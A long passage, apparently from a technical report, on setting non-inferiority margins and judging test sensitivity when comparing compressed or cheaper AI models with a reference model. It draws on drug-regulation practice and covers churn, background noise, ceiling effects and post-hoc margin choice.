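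The contrast between MMLU and GPQA is not purely one of difficulty, though. The counts in Singh's table show that all the MMLU comparisons come from the older community copies and all the GPQA ones from the newer vendor copies, so some of the gap in churn must reflect better compression. Difficulty also affects churn indirectly. With the same 4-bit method, Dutta and colleagues found churn of 8–16% on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Difficulty is still a poor guide to churn, which an evaluator needs to know.

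Singh's figures apply only to compressed copies. Models trained separately disagree more often. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. It found that pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15, compared with 4.2 for Singh's compressed copies. For two models that each score 65%, a factor of 2.15 implies churn of about 21%. Showing non-inferiority with a 2-point margin would then take about 3,300 items.

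The safest course is to run a pilot on the actual pair of models. A pilot of 200 items costs little but gives only a rough estimate. If it shows 10% churn, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Churn may also be predictable from the models' output probabilities. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates churn to the square root of divergence, a measure of how far apart those probabilities are. If this rule holds for a new pair, cutting the divergence to a quarter would halve the churn.

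Standard calculators need some care because many assume separate samples. In one of Kotawala's examples, detecting a difference between scores of 65% and 60% takes 1,028 items when the correlation between the models' successes is 0.30. With three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala checked, a user who applies the usual adjustment for pairing gets 515, because the output covers the variance of only one model. More items are needed when they come in groups. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items, which was too few for 80% power to detect a gap as large as the one observed in four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised this to six pairs.

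### A model compared with itself

Some churn occurs even without a substitute. Kübler and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness throughout their tests, but when they reran the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B with exactly the same command, 1.3% of the items changed between right and wrong. Switching to different software, different hardware or a single processor produced churn of 2.4% to 2.8%, although in theory these changes should not affect the answers.

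The cause is rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits. That order depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests the computer is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the numbers can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

It helps to run the reference model against itself, under the same conditions as the main comparison, to measure how much churn to expect when nothing has changed. Against a background of 1.3% to 2.8%, the FP8 copy's 8.7% churn is clearly a change in behaviour, even though its score hardly moved. Background churn also sets a minimum number of items for any claim. With 2% churn, it would take about 1,240 items to show that the reference model is non-inferior to itself at a margin of 1 point.

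The self-comparison also helps prevent reading too much into small differences. Across all the benchmarks together, the four unchanged setups scored within 0.14 points of the original run, but on one small benchmark, one of them scored 0.53 points better. Treating half a point as a real change would have produced a false alarm.

Background churn has to be measured at the same settings as the comparison, because it can be much higher at other settings. For another experiment, Kübler and colleagues raised the randomness until about 20% of MMLU-Pro items changed from run to run. At that setting, a substitute with 20% churn would differ from the reference model no more than the reference model differs from itself. An evaluator who averages several runs of each item to reduce this noise can replace churn in the planning formula with the variance of the per-item differences.

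Compression also adds randomness, because two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a sample of ordinary text to decide how to round the model's numbers. Singh made 4-bit copies with both methods, using five different samples, for eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, which method did better depended on the sample. In one of those five, the two methods averaged only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 GSM8K items, with churn of 17.7%. Even a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin would have needed 2,730 items.

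A customer who downloads one particular file can test that file without considering how another sample would have turned out. But a claim that a compression method preserves quality needs several samples, and testing a single copy on more items doesn't replace them.

### How the marking rule can change the score

A grading program has to find the answer in a model's text before it can mark it. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting answers from the same responses moved the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.232 to 0.566. The strict rule found no valid answer in 617 responses, but a more lenient program marked 336 of them correct. Often the model had put a dollar sign in front of the number.

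This is one model on one task, but the gap of 33 points is far larger than most losses from compression. Singh also tested the uncompressed model with other settings on 200 GSM8K problems. Turning off the chat template, which formats the prompt as a conversation, changed the marks on 32% of the items, compared with an average of 28.7% for compressed copies of the same model.

If the evaluator marks the two models under different rules, adding items does not shrink the resulting error. It only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong difference. Using the same rule for both is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose a substitute solves the problems equally well but writes dollar signs more often. Under the strict rule, which rejects dollar signs, it would appear to have lost much of its mathematical ability. Reading a few dozen of the lost items would reveal the problem. But if the customer's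 own software also rejects dollar signs, the loss is real for that customer.

### Is churn itself a loss of quality?

Dutta and colleagues brought churn, which they called "flips", to the attention of people who compress models. They tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original while up to 13.6% of the items flipped. They argued that because a compressed model is meant to stand in for the original, its evaluation should measure how much it differs from the original as well as how capable it is.

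Dutta and colleagues also argued that flips are a sign of worse quality. Their evidence came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. For the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to have lower grades. But three of the six copies of the 13B model scored higher than their original, one of them by 0.35. They attributed these gains to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also account for some of the 70B losses, especially since all six copies were compared with a single score for the original, which may have been high by chance. Dutta and colleagues acknowledged that flips are "only a warning" and may not lead to visible harm.

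Kübler and colleagues, who took both rules of thumb described earlier from Dutta and colleagues, reject churn as a test of quality. Their best evidence is that the FP8 copy and the 8-bit cache had nearly equal churn, but only the cache had a detectable loss. They also point out that churn has no natural null hypothesis, because its expected value for an unchanged model is not zero. A self-comparison partly provides one, but it tests whether the behaviour changed, not whether it got worse.

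*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates these two questions by splitting flips into "drops" (losses) and "leapfrogs" (gains). If *f* is the share of flips that are gains, the change in score is churn × (2*f* − 1). The company's substitute had nine flips, two of them gains, so its score changed by 18% × (4/9 − 1), or −10 points. If gains and losses are equal, the score doesn't change, however many flips there are. Singh similarly wants developers to report churn beside the net difference, since neither can replace the other.

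Kübler and colleagues have the stronger argument about accuracy, because a high flip rate is not evidence of a lower score. But many vendors promise more than an equal score. If a vendor sells a compressed copy as a drop-in replacement, a flip rate well above the reference model's own background rate counts against that claim. A customer may have tuned prompts and safety checks to the old model's answers, and will have to test them again even if the new model gets just as many right.

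## Choosing the margin

Widening the margin from 2 points to 5 cuts the number of test items needed to about a sixth, and almost any substitute will pass if the margin is wide enough. A non-inferiority claim therefore means little unless someone can justify its margin. Drug regulators have a method for justifying margins that also works for models, with some changes.

### M1 and M2

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the final version of the 2010 draft mentioned earlier, uses two margins. M1 is the full effect over a placebo that regulators can safely assume the existing drug has. A new drug that falls short of the existing one by less than M1 must still be better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept. It cannot exceed M1, and in trials of heart drugs it is usually half of M1, so that the new drug preserves at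 least half of the existing drug's benefit.

The FDA set a margin this way for reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Pooled results from earlier placebo-controlled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, gave an estimated 2.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 2.1. The FDA used that lower bound as M1. It required a new drug to keep at least half of that effect, so M2 was 1.05 percentage points. A trial of reteplase against streptokinase ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved the drug. Halving the 2.6 estimate instead would have given a margin of 1.3 points, which allows one more death per 400 patients.

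The FDA says that one half is the typical fraction at least partly because trials that preserve 60% or more of the effect become impractically large. In antibiotic trials, where the drugs have large effects, the usual margin is 10 to 15 percentage points. The agency is also more flexible about M2 than about M1. A trial that fails to rule out a loss of M1 has not shown that the drug works at all, but ruling out a loss of 52% of M1 when the plan said 50% may be good enough. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy (PERT)* (Konstan, Ramsey and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the 50% rule a starting point for discussion. It describes a trial of a digestive enzyme with a margin of 15 points of fat absorption, which did not show non-inferiority because the confidence interval included a loss of 16 points.

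In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued that M1 should be enough without M2 and called the choice of a fraction "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". The FDA kept M2 and did not redefine it, as Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported.

European regulators are asking for more justification. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline, which would replace its 2005 guideline on margins, was open for comment until May 2026. It accepts a preserved fraction as a way to show that a drug works at all, but not as a reason to call the loss acceptable. If the old drug has a large effect, losing half of it may matter a great deal, so investigators have to explain what the loss would mean for patients. If no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters,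 the draft says they should acknowledge this instead of choosing a margin just because a trial could meet it.

### When the old effect no longer holds

M1 comes from past trials, and the new trial usually has no placebo group to check it. Investigators therefore have to assume that the existing drug still works as well as it did in those trials, which is called the constancy assumption.

*COVID-19 vaccine trials* (Fleming, Krause and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly a comparison can mislead when investigators wrongly assume that an established vaccine's efficacy hasn't changed. Suppose the established vaccine prevents 95% of cases over two months but only 88% over six, and investigators compare it for six months with a new vaccine that prevents 30%. For every 100 cases that would have occurred without vaccination, 70 occur with the new vaccine and 12 with the old one, a ratio of 5.8. Investigators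 who believe the old vaccine still prevents 95% will assume 5 cases with it, calculate 5.8 × 5, or 29, with the new one, and credit the new vaccine with 71% efficacy rather than its true 30%.

The FDA faced a milder version of this problem with the clot-dissolving drugs. Deaths in the placebo groups were falling as general care improved. A drug that prevented the same proportion of deaths would therefore save fewer lives, so 2.1 points was no longer a safe figure for M1. For later drugs of this type, the agency used the ratio of death rates instead of the difference. Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, calls this shrinking advantage "placebo creep".

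Sometimes no margin is possible. Five of six trials of aspirin after a heart attack found fewer deaths with aspirin than with a placebo, but in the largest trial 10.9% of the aspirin group died, compared with 9.7% of the placebo group. The FDA concluded that aspirin could not be the existing drug in a non-inferiority trial that measured deaths. Likewise, a model that beats its predecessor on some benchmarks and loses on others has no dependable advantage, so no margin can preserve half of it.

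### A placebo for models

For a model, the baseline that replaces the placebo is a fallback, meaning whatever the customer would use without either the reference model or the substitute. If the reference model scores 80%, the candidates give:

| Fallback | Fallback's score | Reference model's advantage (points) | Margin that preserves half (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model, and the task goes undone | 0% | 80 | 40 |
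| Guessing among four options | 25% | 55 | 27.5 |
| The previous model | 70% | 10 | 5 |
| A good cheap model already on sale | 76% | 4 | 2 |

The top two rows illustrate the European objection. A substitute that scored 45% would preserve more than half of the advantage over doing nothing, but no customer would call it acceptable. A better fallback is the best model the customer can already get at the substitute's price. M1 then remains useful, because a substitute that loses all of it is no better than that model.

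With the previous model as the fallback, the margin is 5 points only if the ten-point advantage is known almost exactly. Suppose the evaluator measured it on 1,000 shared items with 20% churn. The standard error is about 1.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 7.3 to 12.7. Under the FDA's method, M1 is the lower end of that interval, 7.3 points, and the margin is half of M1, or 3.65 points. The company in the earlier examples, whose churn is 18%, would then need about 835 questions instead of about 445.

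An evaluator of models can avoid much of this by running the fallback on the same items. The European draft describes the equivalent drug trial, which compares the new drug, the old drug and a placebo, as scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. Testing a weak model harms nobody. The evaluator can then test the preserved fraction directly by subtracting the average of the other two models' scores from the substitute's score on each item. If the entire 90% interval for the mean of these differences is above zero, the substitute preserves more than half of the advantage. If the other two models score 80% and 70%, for example, the substitute has to beat 75% by more than chance would explain.

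Constancy then depends on whether the benchmark items resemble what customers send now. Suppose the reference model scores 80% and the fallback 70% on the benchmark, but they score 95% and 92% on the company's real questions, most of which are easy. A substitute with a true score of 91% on the real questions is within 5 points of the reference model but worse than the fallback. The right margin for that traffic is 1.5 points.

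The advantage can also shrink when the model is used with other tools. The FDA notes that doctors no longer know how much one class of heart drug adds, because patients now take other drugs alongside it. Similarly, a search tool that supplies the facts may narrow the gap between a strong model and a weak one. Testing on recent customer requests, in the software the customer uses, is the best protection against both problems.

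### Points, recovery and error rates

A margin can be a fixed number of points, a share of the reference model's score ("97.5% recovery") or a limit on extra errors ("at most 10% more"). These three coincide when the reference model scores 80%, and diverge elsewhere:

| Reference model's score | Fixed margin | 97.5% recovery | At most 10% more errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2 points | 1 point | 6 points |
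| 60% | 2 points | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% | 2 points | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

Recovery is the oddest measure because a fixed recovery threshold allows the smallest drop in points when the reference model is weak. It also includes points that a model could earn by guessing. If the reference model scores 40% on a test with four options per question, random guessing achieves 62.5% recovery, and a copy with 90% recovery has lost 4 of the 15 points by which the reference model beat chance.

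Requiring 99% recovery sets a strict non-inferiority margin. At a score of 80%, it allows a loss of 0.8 points, and showing non-inferiority with 10% churn would take about 9,700 items. At a score of 40%, it would take about 38,600. A vendor who reports 99% recovery on a few hundred items is giving an estimate without setting a margin or testing against it.

The margin is uncertain when it depends on the reference model's measured score. *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* (Sandie, Molinari and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for a trial of HIV care in Cameroon, where the margin was 25% of the reference group's average gain in immune cells. The test uses a single quantity, the new group's average gain minus 75% of the reference group's. To test for 99% recovery, an evaluator can subtract 0.99 times the reference model's score from the substitute's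 score on each item, then check that the confidence interval for the average difference lies above zero.

Error ratios are better justified because they may stay constant when the difficulty of the test changes. The FDA describes four hypothetical studies in which a drug always prevents a quarter of bad outcomes. The drug lowers the rate of bad outcomes by 20 percentage points in patients who would have an 80% rate on placebo, but by 5 points in patients who would have a 20% rate. A 20-point margin based on the first group would be four times the drug's entire effect in the second.

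When an effect is measured as a ratio, preserving half of it on a logarithmic scale means taking the square root. Six trials of the blood thinner warfarin implied that patients without it would have at least 1.898 times as many strokes and similar events. The square root, 1.378, was M2 for a newer drug, ximelagatran. Ximelagatran's interval reached 2.12, so it missed both this margin and the full 1.898. For models that make errors on 20% and 30% of items, the ratio is 1.5 and its square root is 1.22. The substitute could then make errors on up to 24.5% of items, a margin of 4.5 points instead of the 5 given by halving the difference.

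The ratio between two models' error rates may not be constant across tests, though existing benchmark results would often be enough to check. These ratios are also very hard to estimate when scores are nearly perfect. The fixed margin is the easiest to interpret for a customer who pays for each failure, because 2 points means 20 more failures in every 1,000 requests, whatever the starting score.

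### Putting a price on the loss

None of the margins so far depends on how much the customer saves. In health economics, *Much Cheaper, Almost as Good* (Nelson, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) calls a slightly worse but much cheaper treatment "decrementally cost-effective" if it saves at least $100,000 for each quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health) lost. Only nine of 2,128 published comparisons qualified. Such trades are much more common among AI models, where a smaller model from the same family may cost a small fraction as much.

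If switching saves *s* dollars per task and each extra failure costs *f* dollars, the customer breaks even when the success rate falls by *s*/*f*. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Meta's Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder and scored 36 on the firm's composite index, against Wonder's 44. Suppose a customer pays 50 cents per task for Wonder and would pay one cent for Ember. If a failure costs $5 to put right, the break-even loss is 0.49/5, or 9.8 percentage points. If it costs $50, the break-even loss is about 1 percentage point.

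If the eight-point gap carried over to the customer's own tasks, switching would save money in the first case but not in the second. In general, it would save money whenever a failure costs less than about 12 times the price of a Wonder task. But the customer would have to measure the loss on real tasks and compare its upper limit with the margin, because a point on a composite index does not equal one task in a hundred. Much like M1, the break-even loss is the most the customer could accept, because at that point failures cost as much as switching saves. A customer who wants to keep half of the saving would set the margin at half the break-even loss.

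*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) makes a similar allowance when testing whether a model can replace human annotators. The test measures how often the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as the person it would replace. It then gives the model an allowance for being cheaper, with suggested values of 0.2 when it replaces experts and 0.1 when it replaces crowd workers. Experts cost more, but mistakes in their work may also matter most, and the allowance reflects only the saving. It is also a rule of thumb that would be the same for two projects with very different budgets.

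Regulators disagree about whether an advantage elsewhere should widen the margin. The FDA permits a larger M2 if the new drug is safer or has another important benefit. The European draft does not let investigators widen the margin for assumed advantages. They should instead keep the usual margin, demonstrate the advantage, and then weigh it against any loss of efficacy. The European concern is mainly that benefits might not materialise, which applies less to a lower price because the price is known in advance. Putting a monetary value on the lost performance is reasonable when the customer who saves the money also suffers the failures, and when each failure costs roughly the same. The average cost per failure is a poor guide if one failure in 10,000 is a disaster.

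### Margins in recent papers

Recent AI papers have used different margins. Singh used 2 points for compressed copies of models, Guo and colleagues used 5 to compare ways of prompting, and the puzzle benchmark NOLLI used 10 to compare English with Korean. A margin preserves half of the reference model's advantage over its fallback only if that advantage is at least twice the margin, so a 10-point margin requires an advantage of at least 20 points. The choice of margin can decide the result, as it did for 12 of the 15 pairs in the experiment with AI mathematics tutors.

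A ten-point margin has a precedent in medicine. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) surveyed trials and found that ten points was the median margin among those with yes-or-no outcomes. The existing treatments in those trials succeeded 82% of the time on average, so a ten-point loss would raise failures from 18% to 28%. This precedent does not justify a ten-point margin for a model whose fallback performs almost as well.

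Quality ratings need a margin in points on the rating scale. On a five-point scale, the average can fall by a quarter of a point because one answer in four got one point worse or because one in 16 fell from the top mark to the bottom. A margin on the average should therefore come with a limit on the share of very bad answers.

Another common choice is 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. That convention is based on how much two distributions overlap, not on how much a loss matters. On a right-or-wrong test with a score of 80%, the standard deviation is 40 points, so the margin is 8 points. At 95%, the margin is about 4.4 points, and a loss that large would nearly double the errors. The margin also depends on which standard deviation the evaluator uses. If scores are paired and the models differ in correctness on 10% of items, the item-by-item differences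 have a standard deviation of about 32 points, and the margin becomes 6.3 points.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) bases its margin on human disagreement. The study replaced one annotator at a time with GPT-4o mini and measured the change in the group's agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The margin was a fraction of the difference in agreement between two all-human groups. The less consistent the people are, the larger the loss this margin allows, although it seems fair to require no more of a model than people achieve.

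Their own control experiment exposes a bigger problem. They also replaced people with random labels, which makes a natural placebo:

| Task | Human agreement | With the model | With random labels | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating films | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Judging political statements | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

For films, random labels reduced agreement by 0.035, so the margin would let the model lose about 70% of what a person contributes. For political statements, they reduced it by only 0.008, because one person hardly matters in a group of 43. The margin was four times the whole effect, which would violate the FDA's rule that the margin (M2) cannot exceed the whole effect (M1). It was also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten repetitions.

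The model passed on films (p = 0.004) and failed on political statements (p = 0.155). The random labels came closer to passing on the political statements (p = 0.092) than the model did. This test is therefore poor evidence for He and colleagues' conclusion that models substitute less well for people in fact-checking, though the conclusion may be true.

Run-to-run variation, the standard behind "task-lossless" compression, has a related weakness as a margin, because a steady loss of the same size would not average out over many requests as the original model's variation does.

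### Margins chosen after the results

A substitute passes at any margin above the upper end of its interval, so anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that lets it pass. The Llama copy with the 8-bit cache, which failed at a margin of 1 point, would pass at 1.2. The investigators in the digestive-enzyme trial could have claimed non-inferiority with a margin of 17. The FDA does not accept a margin that investigators set after they know the results, and the European draft strongly discourages setting one then, because investigators can hardly prove that the data did not influence their choice.

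AI developers have more opportunity than drug companies to choose a margin that fits results they have already seen, since they may run the same benchmarks hundreds of times before a release. Showing that the margin was set before the final test proves little if the developer already knew roughly what the scores would be. Testing on new items is a stronger safeguard. Publishing the interval, or the counts of losses and gains, also lets readers apply their own margin.

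### Do declared margins protect anyone?

Even with a margin fixed in advance, many treatments that are worse than the old one may pass. Gladstone and Vach collected the margins of 174 medical trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times, drawing the new treatment's true effect from an assumed distribution. They then counted how often a treatment that passed was worse.

The share of worse treatments among those that pass such trials depends on their share among those that enter. If half of the treatments that enter are worse, an average of 36% of those that pass are worse. If 69% are worse at entry, the average is 52%, and if 84% are, it is 68%. The margins filter out some worse treatments, but not many. In the 69% scenario, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse. For trials with death as the main outcome, the chance was 41%.

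These figures count even the slight losses that a non-inferiority test deliberately permits. Gladstone and Vach also cite two reviews in which new treatments were on average about as good as old ones, which makes the first scenario the most realistic for medicine. The third is probably more realistic for AI models. Most smaller models are at least slightly worse than the larger model in the same family, and seven of the 13 compressed copies that Kübler and colleagues tested were detectably worse. A buyer should expect a "non-inferior" cheap model to be somewhat worse, by less than the margin, and these losses can add up if each substitute becomes the next reference model.

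Gladstone and Vach propose a third margin, M3, narrow enough that even in the middle scenario, fewer than half of the treatments that pass are worse. For a trial with 80% power, M3 is 7 percentage points when the existing treatment succeeds 80% of the time and 4 points when it succeeds 90% of the time. For continuous outcomes, M3 is 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations, about half the median margin of 0.42 they found in practice. That range gives the 0.2 convention some support, but only if no more than about 69% of candidates are worse.

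### Who should choose?

Developers are the obvious choice to set the margin because they can do so before release and have the means to run a large test. They also profit from a wide margin. In medicine, Gladstone and Vach found no sign that sponsors exploit this. The median chance that a treatment that passed was actually worse was 56%, whether or not a drug company sponsored the trial. But drug companies often have to agree on the margin with a regulator before the trial starts, and AI developers rarely do.

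Users know what a failure costs them, and one margin can't suit them all. A company that drafts advertising copy might accept a 5-point loss, while a tax adviser might reject even a 1-point loss from the same model. Most users, however, cannot assemble thousands of test items, and many will choose a model before they have thought about a margin. It is therefore more practical for developers to publish the paired results and for users to compare the interval with their own break-even loss.

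A regulator can stop developers from choosing a margin that suits them by fixing one for a whole field, as drug regulators do for some diseases. The objection is that the right margin changes with circumstances. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, Fleming and colleagues proposed a looser margin for new ones, since a somewhat weaker vaccine was much better than none. Compared with a vaccine with 95% efficacy, their stricter margin allowed about 3.4 times as many cases and the looser one 9.8 times, though they suggested that a cap of three or four times might be sensible. AI models and their prices change faster than vaccines do, so a fixed margin could soon be out of date.

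The case for a regulator is strongest when the people who keep the savings are not the people harmed by the failures. A hospital that moves its patient helpline to a cheaper model keeps the savings, while the extra errors harm its patients. The hospital's break-even loss would then be far too generous, because most of the harm from a failure does not appear in its accounts.

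## Ceiling effects: when a test cannot show a loss

Even a well-justified margin is useless if the test lacks assay sensitivity, meaning that it cannot detect a loss of that size. For example, two models may score alike on simple arithmetic even though one is much worse at accounting.

Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". When a developer claims that a cheaper model is no worse, an insensitive test will probably miss any loss, and the claim succeeds. A claim that a new model is better would probably fail on the same test, because the test would miss the improvement.

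Their extreme example is a drug trial in which a fault in the random assignment leaves half of each group taking the new drug and half taking the old one. The two groups will do about equally well however bad the new drug is. The same problem would arise in a model comparison if a routing error sent half of each model's requests to the other model. The expected difference would be zero, and testing more items would only narrow the interval around zero.

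A small sample widens the confidence interval, which makes non-inferiority harder to show. An insensitive test moves the measured difference between the models towards zero, and the interval can also be narrow.

### Hiding a loss among easy items

Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 hard items, a substitute fails 70 that the original model solves and solves 30 that the original fails. Its score is 4 points lower, and churn is 10%. The evaluator then adds 4,000 easy items that both models solve.

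| | Hard items only | With the easy items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Losses and gains | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| Churn | 10% | 2% |
| Net difference (points) | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 90% interval (points) | 2.4 to 5.6 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Result at a 2-point margin | Unacceptably worse | Non-inferior |

McNemar's test shows a clear loss both times because it uses only the 70 and 30 items on which the two models differ. The non-inferiority result reverses because a 2-point margin on 5,000 items allows a net loss of 100 items, and all 100 can be hard ones, which makes the margin on the hard items 10 points.

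If four-fifths of a customer's requests really are that easy, the diluted figure is right and the customer will lose 0.8 points. But the easy items also shrink the reference model's advantage over the fallback. If the fallback is 10 points behind on the hard items and level on the easy ones, a margin that preserves half of this advantage is 5 points on the hard items and 1 point on the full set. The upper limits of 5.6 and 1.1 both exceed these margins, so the substitute fails either way. Basing the margin on the fallback's results on the same items therefore protects against dilution, unlike a fixed 2-point margin.

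### Near the top and bottom of the scale

A benchmark can also become too easy because models have improved. If the reference model scores 99% and the substitute 97%, the loss is only 2 points, but the errors have tripled. On a million requests, that means 30,000 failures instead of 10,000.

Such a benchmark also takes few items to pass. Two models that both score 99% can disagree on at most 2% of items, so the planning formula requires only about 310 items to show non-inferiority with a margin of 2 points. Sets of harmful requests that nearly every model refuses have the same weakness.

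A test can also fail to show a loss when the reference model scores near zero, which is called a floor effect. If the reference model solves 3% of the items, a 2-point margin lets the substitute lose almost two-thirds of those successes. The Remote Labor Index, for example, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human graders decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article on the index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six, when the index appeared in October 2025. An agent that completed none would have been 2.5 points behind, with an upper confidence limit of about 4.2 points, and would have passed as non-inferior at a margin of 5 points.

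Items that both models fail also reduce the measured loss. In the tests of Llama 3.3 70B by Kübler and colleagues, one 8-bit copy lost 0.61 points on 20,282 items. If they had included the 5,000 mathematics problems they left out, and both models had failed them all, the loss would have been 0.49 points.

### Items that never change

Large benchmarks contain many items of both kinds. In the high-randomness experiment described earlier, Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. On 5,604 questions, or 47%, the model was right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten.

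They would remove these questions to save computing time. This should not reduce statistical power, because when two models are nearly equal, the observed loss divided by its standard error is close to (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), whatever the total number of items.

In practice, the removed questions provided a little information. They accounted for 356 of the 2,472 changes in a 4-bit copy and 202 of the 1,864 changes with an 8-bit cache. Trimming nearly halves the test, and if those changes had the same balance of losses and gains as the rest, it would lower the ratio by only about 7% and 6%, respectively.

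The meaning of a margin changes much more. Two points on the full benchmark is a net loss of 241 questions. On the 6,428 questions that remain after subtraction (the paper's own count is 6,807), the same loss is 3.7 points. An evaluator who kept the 2-point margin on the trimmed set would in effect be applying a 1.1-point margin to the full benchmark. The evaluator has to decide which mixture of questions the margin refers to before treating either figure as the true one.

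This trimming method suits compressed copies, whose answers change mostly where the original's confidence was already low. It could mislead with a smaller sibling, because if the sibling consistently fails questions that the reference model always gets right, trimming removes losses the test is meant to detect. It would also remove gains on questions the reference model always gets wrong, but a weaker model will usually have fewer of those.

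### Half as good, or just as good

Whether a cheaper model looks like an acceptable substitute can depend heavily on the benchmark, as Anthropic's models show. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and Opus about 21%. If both attempted all 240 projects, the standard error of that 20-point gap is about 4 points, even without pairing the results by project. No plausible margin would make Opus an acceptable substitute for this kind of work.

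In the same table, Opus is slightly ahead on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives head-to-head ratings of 1,800 for Opus and 1,785 for Fable, although Fable more often met the written requirements of the tasks. The two were also nearly level on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. That result, from Anthropic's more detailed system card, compares Opus at its maximum effort setting with Fable at a lower one. At those settings, Opus cost $12.82 per task and Fable $6.72, so Opus was more expensive despite its lower token price.

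Close results like these can occur without a ceiling effect. A head-to-head rating has no maximum, so the AA-Briefcase result means either that the models are about equally good at those tasks or that the graders could not tell their answers apart. The FrontierCode tie is better evidence that the models are similar, because Fable's best score was 49.1%, far below the ceiling, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, which shows that the test can separate strong models.

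The close results may be the relevant ones for many customers. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Fable will not be appreciably better than Opus for most purposes and that its advantage lies in difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic recommends Opus for most coding and knowledge work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model "matches or exceeds" the earlier Fable 5.1 on many evaluations, but such a general statement does not show whether those evaluations resemble a customer's own tasks.

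### Harder items

The remedy is to use items hard enough for a weaker model to fail. Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, had models turn written customer-service rules into executable workflows. With one long prompt, GPT-5.3-chat got the conditions right in about 93% of rules with one or two condition-action pairs, but in almost none with more than 15. A redesigned system using the same model still got more than 55% right at 13 to 15 pairs. An evaluator who tested only short rules would have missed most of the difference between the two systems.

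Items can also be too hard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard set for an employee. If the models were scored only on whether they met that standard, all six would tie, though they are unlikely to be equally useful.

A set of hard items also overstates the loss on ordinary requests. Reporting results for the hard items and a sample of ordinary requests separately, each with its own margin, is better than pooling them in proportions that nobody has justified.

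### Measuring ability instead of points

Item-response models, which educational testing has used for decades, try to allow for difficulty. In the simplest version, each item has a difficulty, each test-taker has an ability, and

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A fall from 99% to 97% lowers the log-odds from 4.60 to 3.48. The same loss of ability on harder items would lower a score from 60% to 33%. What looks like a 2-point loss on an easy test may therefore be a 27-point loss on a hard one.

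A statistical model of ability cannot add information that the test items lack. An item's information about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so an item with a 50% chance provides about 25 times as much as one with a 99% chance. On a saturated benchmark, the interval for the difference in ability will therefore be very wide. This is an advantage for honest testing, because the result will usually be inconclusive if the margin is set in units of ability, whereas a margin in points would have produced a pass.

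But the simple version assumes that one ability explains success on every item. A small model may keep its grammar but lose its knowledge of tax law, and a single ability score would then be inaccurate for both. Estimating item difficulties also requires results from many models. Few customers could say how many units of ability they are willing to lose. The method is most useful for choosing items and predicting scores on a harder mixture of them. The margin is still set in points on that mixture.

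### Margins on errors

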